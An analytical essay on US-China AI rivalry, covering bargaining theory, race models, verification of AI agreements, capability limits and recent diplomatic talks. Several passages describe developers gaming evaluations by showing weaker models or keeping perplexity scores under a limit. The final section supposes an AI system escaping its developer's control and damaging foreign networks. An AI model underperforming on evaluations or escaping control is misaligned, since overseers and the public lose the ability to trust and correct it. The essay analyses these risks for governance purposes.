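In a September 2025 paper in *Nature*, DeepSeek reported that turning V3 into R1 had cost an additional $294,000, and it acknowledged in the supplementary material that it had used Nvidia A100 chips in preparatory work. The research firm SemiAnalysis had already estimated that the company had spent more than $500 million on chips. Even if that estimate is several times too high, DeepSeek spent far more on chips than the cost of one training run.

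DeepSeek's original figure seems to have been accurate for what it covered, but observers mistook the cost of one training run for the cost of developing the ability to do it. DeepSeek's private information concerned what the figure left out, and US export controls gave the company a reason not to discuss its chips in detail. The error matters for bargaining because it affects estimates of future strength. If a few million dollars really were enough to build a frontier model, chip controls could do little to preserve an American lead.

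Outsiders can test DeepSeek's models even though they can't check its accounts. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested three DeepSeek models and found that they lagged behind American ones. It also found that one American model cost 35% less on average to use for similar results. The centre belongs to the Commerce Department, which has an interest in promoting American AI, but other researchers can download the DeepSeek models and repeat the tests.

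### Whether opacity makes war more likely

Kreps thinks the period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous, because governments don't know what their rivals can do. She compares it with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises while deeply unsure of each other. She would therefore prefer AGI to come quickly, as long as rivals can follow the progress. Her argument assumes that governments can see things like benchmark results and the scale of training. If companies keep their best models to themselves, that assumption fails, and faster progress gives rivals less time to find out what they are facing.

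Kreps's argument is also hard to treat as Fearon's mechanism because it draws on Robert Jervis's security dilemma, in which states that can't tell defensive from offensive preparations assume the worst. In Fearon's 1995 bargaining model, underestimating a rival's present strength makes war more likely, but a state that overestimates it demands less, which makes war less likely. Assuming the worst leads to war mainly when the fear is about the future, which is a commitment problem rather than one of private information.

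AI could cause overconfidence as well as fear. Rendall and colleagues warn that a cyberattack might cripple a country's forces without its knowledge, so that it enters a confrontation expecting too much of them. Fearon makes nearly the opposite point in his chapter in the 2025 volume. He argues that leaders who know an enemy may have penetrated their systems will be less sure that any complex operation will work, and that this doubt could mildly favor peace if both sides share it.

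Delaney, who gives the commitment problem more weight, notes that transparency could backfire. A country might learn that its rival is closer to superintelligence than it had thought, and attack before the rival pulls far ahead.

### Why a promise of restraint is hard to believe

Patell and Guest give two reasons why China might doubt a US promise not to use a decisive strategic advantage to threaten China's survival. First, AI would change the balance of power so much that present behaviour is a poor guide to future behaviour. A government that planned to exploit such an advantage would gain by appearing restrained until it had one. Second, governments and their aims change, so even a sincere promise may not bind whoever holds power later.

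The usual penalties for breaking a promise may be too small to deter it. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States gained from it. Other countries normally punish a broken promise in their later dealings with the offender, but a state with a decisive advantage might no longer need their cooperation.

But Patell and Guest argue that reassurance becomes easier if the adversary is uncertain. A simplified calculation shows why. Let everything at stake between the two countries be worth 1. Suppose China has half of it, and a war would give China an even chance of getting everything, with losses of k from the fighting. War is then worth 0.5 − k to China. If China waits, it keeps its half unless the United States gains a decisive advantage and uses it to take everything, which happens with probability q. Waiting is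 worth 0.5 × (1 − q), so China does better to attack only if q is greater than 2k. If k is 0.1, q must be above 20%.

China may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get one, or that it would use one in this way. If China puts these probabilities at 50%, 60% and 80%, q is 24% and attacking looks better. Reassurance that lowered only the last probability to 60% would reduce q to 18%, and waiting would look better. If China were certain of the first two, the United States would have to get the last one below 20%, which is much harder.

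A US promise may not have to last forever, because China might expect to catch up eventually and would need to trust the United States only until then. So uncertainty about a future leap in AI can help keep the peace, even though uncertainty about present strength makes bargaining harder.

### Nuclear weapons and the fear of being second

Fearon's chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues gives reasons to think that q is low and k is high. He argues that advanced AI is very unlikely to free a country from the threat of nuclear retaliation. To disarm a well-prepared nuclear state, an attacker would have to find and destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and hidden weapons almost at once. The attack would require thousands of steps to go right, and no one could rehearse them realistically. The defender could also add decoys and disconnect its command systems from outside networks.

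Even a perfect missile defence would not protect a country from nuclear attack, since a rival could smuggle nuclear devices into its territory or send them into its ports by underwater drone. Fearon uses North Korea to show how little economic size matters to a nuclear power's security. It has about 2% of China's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. He concludes that being second to AGI would not expose a nuclear power to conquest, so the prospect of coming second does not justify panic or very dangerous policies.

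In the calculation above, if k is more than 0.5, China does better by waiting, even if it is certain to lose everything at stake. An all-out nuclear war could easily put k above that level. A government that expected to be destroyed anyway might decide not to wait, but on Fearon's account even a country with far superior AI could not safely try to destroy it.

Mueller replies, in effect, that leaders act on what they believe, so they may attack if they think a rival is about to gain an overwhelming advantage, even if that advantage would never have materialised. He mentions Japan in 1941 as a state that launched a disastrous war out of strategic desperation.

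This is a serious objection to any argument that relies on leaders sharing Fearon's analysis, but it affects q much more than k. A successful AI-enabled first strike is speculative, whereas leaders already know the other side has nuclear weapons. Fear of what AI might do in ten years doesn't make it safer to bomb American data centres today. Mueller himself says an attack requires both a motive and a failure of deterrence. He adds that China might prefer to let American companies do the expensive work and then copy them, in which case it would rather spy on their labs than destroy them.

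Mistaken beliefs are likely to do more damage when states think they have little to lose by acting on them. Even a modest fear might seem to justify covert sabotage, for example, and the victim might retaliate with a larger attack. The same danger exists in a crisis that has already begun. Fearon thinks a planned nuclear first strike is unlikely, but he worries more about each side fearing the other's attack in a tense confrontation. Rendall and colleagues agree that such fears could make states quick to attack even if the fears were unjustified.

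The same fear could do harm even if it doesn't lead to an attack. Patell and Guest note that foreign governments worried about an American advantage might develop and deploy AI more recklessly to keep up.

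## Whether disclosure and verification would make an AI race safer

Verification means checking a rival's claim, or its compliance with an agreement, without relying on its word. In Fearon's model, verification should make war less likely because a state learns things it could not believe if its rival merely said them. But in an AI race, the same knowledge can make both sides less careful.

### Checking one fact about a rival

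In the worked example, A knew only that B's cost of war was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.4. A demanded 0.65, and the risk of war was 37.5%. Suppose inspectors can now tell A only whether B's cost is above or below 0.2.

If the cost is below 0.2, a demand of x leads to war with probability (x − 0.5) ÷ 0.2. A's expected payoff is

[(x − 0.5) ÷ 0.2] × 0.4 + [(0.7 − x) ÷ 0.2] × x

which simplifies to 5.5x − 5x² − 1. The slope, 5.5 − 10x, is zero at x = 0.55. At that demand the risk of war is 0.05 ÷ 0.2, or 25%.

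If the cost is above 0.2, every B will accept a demand of 0.70. A's payoff from a higher demand x is 6.5x − 5x² − 1.4, which falls as x rises above 0.70, so A demands 0.70 and there is no war. The two cases are equally likely, so the average risk of war is half of 25%, or 12.5%.

| B's cost of war | B's payoff without inspection | B's payoff with inspection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.47 (fights) | 0.47 (fights) |
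| 0.10 | 0.40 (fights) | 0.45 |
| 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

Most low-cost Bs gain from this rough check, although none of them would gain if A learned their exact cost. But a B with a cost of 0.3 now faces a demand of 0.70 instead of 0.65, so it has a reason to keep the inspectors out.

Keeping the inspectors out may not help B. If every B with a cost below 0.2 admits them, A can infer that any B that refuses has a higher cost, and will demand 0.70 from it anyway.

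That inference is weaker if some states refuse for other reasons. Suppose that half of the low-cost Bs also turn the inspectors away, because a visit would expose gaps in their defences. A third of the refusals then come from Bs that would rather fight than concede 0.70. A's best demand after a refusal is still 0.70, so all of these Bs fight. The overall risk of war is then about 31%, which removes three quarters of the benefit of inspection. If two thirds or more of the low-cost Bs refuse, inspection has no benefit. Iraq's evasiveness before 2003 was ambiguous in this way.

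### When knowing the gap makes a race more dangerous

In a race, each side decides how much safety to give up for speed. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model two states that are competing to build a dangerous technology. Each has a capability x, which reflects things like its wealth, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a state down, so its performance is k = x − s. The first state wins with probability

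e^(mk₁) ÷ (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

where m is the race's decisiveness, or how far a lead in performance settles who wins. A state with a performance lead of 0.2 wins about 55% of the time if m is 1, and 88% of the time if m is 10.

The winner then uses the technology. With probability s this goes well, and otherwise a disaster harms both states equally. Each state values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and its rival's safe win at 1 − η, where η stands for enmity. If η is 1, a state considers its rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

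Making capabilities public has two opposite effects. States that find they are far apart in capability compete less, since the laggard has little hope of catching up and the leader can be careful. States that find they are close cut safety to get ahead. In the paper's main example, where enmity is 0.9, public information is less risky than private information until m reaches about 6, and more risky above that.

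The danger of a close race is clearest when even the smallest lead guarantees victory. The leader's level of safety is then the gap in capability divided by enmity, capped at 1. With enmity at 0.9, a leader that is 0.45 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.5, while one that is only 0.09 ahead chooses 0.1, which means a 90% chance of disaster.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman studied this extreme case in an earlier model, *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). They found that when enmity is high, public knowledge of capabilities makes a race more dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues built on their model and showed that the result depends on decisiveness.

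Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The United States believed it was behind and built missiles quickly, but by 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Credible disclosure might have prevented that build-up. The launch of Sputnik, by contrast, publicly proved Soviet progress and led President Eisenhower to speed up a satellite programme he had not treated as urgent. Both cases were chosen to fit the model, and they are examples of hurrying, which is not the same as cutting safety.

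Some evidence also suggests that laggards do not become more cautious when they learn they are behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who fell behind tended to choose unsafe development. However, the race was short, and the finding came from exploratory rather than preregistered analysis.

Roussel and colleagues find that states are most tempted to race when they are nearly level, and that moderate uncertainty makes pausing rational under a wider range of conditions. However, they describe the uncertainty as being about whether superintelligence is possible, so their result does not show that hiding the gap between two rivals would help.

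Whether publishing the gap between the United States and China would be dangerous therefore depends partly on how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low in a new field and to rise as researchers become able to predict what their efforts will achieve. In 2023 they warned against hype about AI, citing experts who thought transformative systems were decades away. Progress since then has made those forecasts less reassuring. But decisiveness is hard to measure, and their model leaves out one of the main uses of information, letting rivals slow down together.

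### Catching a rival that keeps going

If two AI developers agree to slow down, each needs to know whether the other has done so, which is difficult if the most advanced work is internal. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can keep pace with safety research or race ahead of it. A firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay, when the rival releases a model. If safety research moves at half the top speed of AI development and the delay is six months, a firm that cheats can gain a lead equal to three months of full-speed work before its rival notices.

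How much a delay in detecting cheating matters depends on how dangerous racing is. If the danger is low, firms race no matter how quickly they would detect cheating. If it is high enough, they can sustain a slowdown despite any delay, because cheating is too risky for the cheater. At levels of danger in between, a slowdown can last only if the delay is short. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators, such as staff from the research group METR, inside companies to report on unreleased models. They think their results might also apply to the United States and China, but Beijing would have to trust the evaluators too.

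Faster detection can also backfire. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), each firm can stop for good, and its rival finds out after a delay. Neither firm is sure that the other is rational enough to ever stop. If trust is very low, both race until disaster. If trust is intermediate, both might stop immediately, but somewhat faster detection can tempt each firm to wait until it has seen the other stop. Stopping first becomes safe again only when detection is faster still.

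An agreement also becomes harder to sustain over time, because a cheater can catch up faster. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, considers a pause between a leader and a follower that is six months behind. Research stops, but both sides keep adding chips, and their computing power doubles every six months. A follower that started cheating on the first day would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader, while one that started after two years would need only 5.74 months.

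The leader then has less time to respond, so deterring cheating takes more monitoring. Each side will pay for monitoring only up to what it gains from the agreement. In Gan's example, the agreement can last until month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to month 31.8, and doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start.

These dates depend heavily on the payoffs that Gan assumed. Under them, cheating at the start of the pause gains a follower little more than cooperating does, so a 32% chance of being caught in time is enough to deter it. A government that feared for its survival would hardly accept a 68% chance that cheating would succeed. Gan also counts only the money spent on monitoring, not what a state might lose by letting inspectors in.

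### What inspectors could check

In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Ben Harack, Robert Trager and colleagues examined how states might check compliance with AI agreements. Several papers in 2026 covered particular methods. Broadly, inspectors could examine chips, what the chips are doing, training runs and the finished models.

Chips are the simplest thing to verify, because inspectors can visit a data centre and count them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates such visits as feasible now, but they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The strictest audits, which would include testing hardware samples and watching continuously for deception, are not yet feasible. A cheaper option is a video tour in which the auditor decides where the camera goes. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes this method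 as fairly established but fairly invasive.

Checking what the chips are doing is harder. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record the data going into and out of a computing cluster, even if the two sides have no processor that both trust. Inspectors could use these records to test a developer's account of its work. The method covers only declared clusters, so it would miss a secret one.

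To verify a limit on training runs, inspectors would have to match declared runs with records of computing use. Research that needs little computing power, such as work on a better algorithm, would be harder for them to check. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible mechanisms for checking limits on research, some meant to find covert projects. It ranks them by an informal judgement of their costs and benefits.

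Evaluations come closest to measuring what a model can do, which is what a rival most wants to know. But a developer could give the evaluator a weaker version of the model or withhold the tools that make it most useful, and a poor result might only mean that the evaluator did not find the right way to use the model. Evaluations are therefore better at showing that a model has an ability than that it lacks one, which is a serious weakness if the aim is to enforce a limit.

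### Why an honest state might refuse

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman ask why states spend so much on weapons when they could agree to hold fewer. This is Fearon's puzzle applied to arming, since both sides could save the money and keep the same balance of power. They argue that an agreement needs enough transparency to expose cheating, but not so much that it endangers the state under inspection. Inspectors who can establish that a state has no secret missiles may also learn where its permitted ones are. If no level of inspection meets both conditions, the states will not reach an agreement, even if they would have kept it.

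Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argue that AI is especially hard to inspect. Nuclear inspectors can visit a power station without learning much about a country's conventional forces. AI is widespread in both the civilian economy and the armed forces, and both may use the same model. To find out what a model is for, inspectors might need to see its algorithms, its training data and how the state uses it, which would expose commercial and military secrets. Vaynman and Volpe call this a "dead zone" for arms control.

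Calling the barriers to verification insurmountable goes too far. The difficulty of telling military from civilian AI matters most if an agreement treats the two differently. A cap on the size of all training runs would apply to both, so inspectors would not need to know what a model was for. They would still need to see a good deal, but methods that record how a computing cluster is used without revealing everything inside it could reduce how much is exposed.

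Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel", a group of leading states and companies that would make military AI easier to recognise. Its members might put digital watermarks in military systems, or run them on special chips and separate networks. Governments could encourage companies to comply by buying only from those that did.

The proposal relies on demanding conditions. Vaynman and Volpe say that being first to AGI must not give a state a massive advantage, secret leads must be short, and cheating must bring only limited gains. A race would be least worrying under these conditions anyway. They also expect commercial pressure to keep most breakthroughs public, which looks less likely if companies keep their best models for internal use. A watermark can identify a military system, but its absence proves little, because a state that cheats would leave it out.

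### Perplexity and the secret cryptographic findings

In late November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to capability, and raise them only when they could show adequate safeguards. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts text. A model that gives every correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and a model that gives every correct word a probability of one in two has a perplexity of 2.

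Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit based on perplexity would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for doing tasks well.

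Under a capability limit, a company that wants to keep developing its model gains by looking weaker than it is. It could keep the model's text-prediction score just inside the limit and improve the model in other ways. An outside evaluator who chose the test text could catch a false score, but an accurate score would still understate what the model can do. Close rivals could also learn from published scores how close they are, and that knowledge makes a highly decisive race more dangerous.

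On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) did not name the algorithms or explain the methods. According to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026), Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed, confirmed the discovery.

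British banks have good reason to believe their own government's experts, but the Chinese government has less, since Britain is a close American ally and might support a useful exaggeration. Still, the agency would lose credibility at home if it raised a false alarm, so the Chinese government should give its word some weight. The two companies also said they would move to newer encryption standards sooner than planned. That costs them something, but it is a weak signal because switching early is sensible anyway.

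A sceptical government could instead ask for a demonstration, by encrypting a message itself and challenging the companies to read it. If they succeeded, they would prove the ability without explaining the method, but they would also reveal which algorithm to replace. The companies say there is no immediate threat, so they may not be able to read such a message yet.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

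The United States and China agreed to new talks on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May 2026, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). The commitments they have announced do not include verification. Former officials told Chow that the talks could give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That gives the United States a reason to take part, but it may also give China a reason to say little.

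The US and Chinese governments held their first AI dialogue in September as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi Jinping's state visit later that month, they agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. In announcements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), both governments promised to exchange views on risks and benefits but did not mention inspections. On 11 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the new dialogue had been launched, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

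The incident channel could be useful even without verification. If an AI system escaped its developer's control and damaged foreign networks, both governments might want to tell each other that it was not an attack. But a government that had launched a covert attack would send the same message, so the other side would want evidence. Neither government has publicly agreed to provide any.
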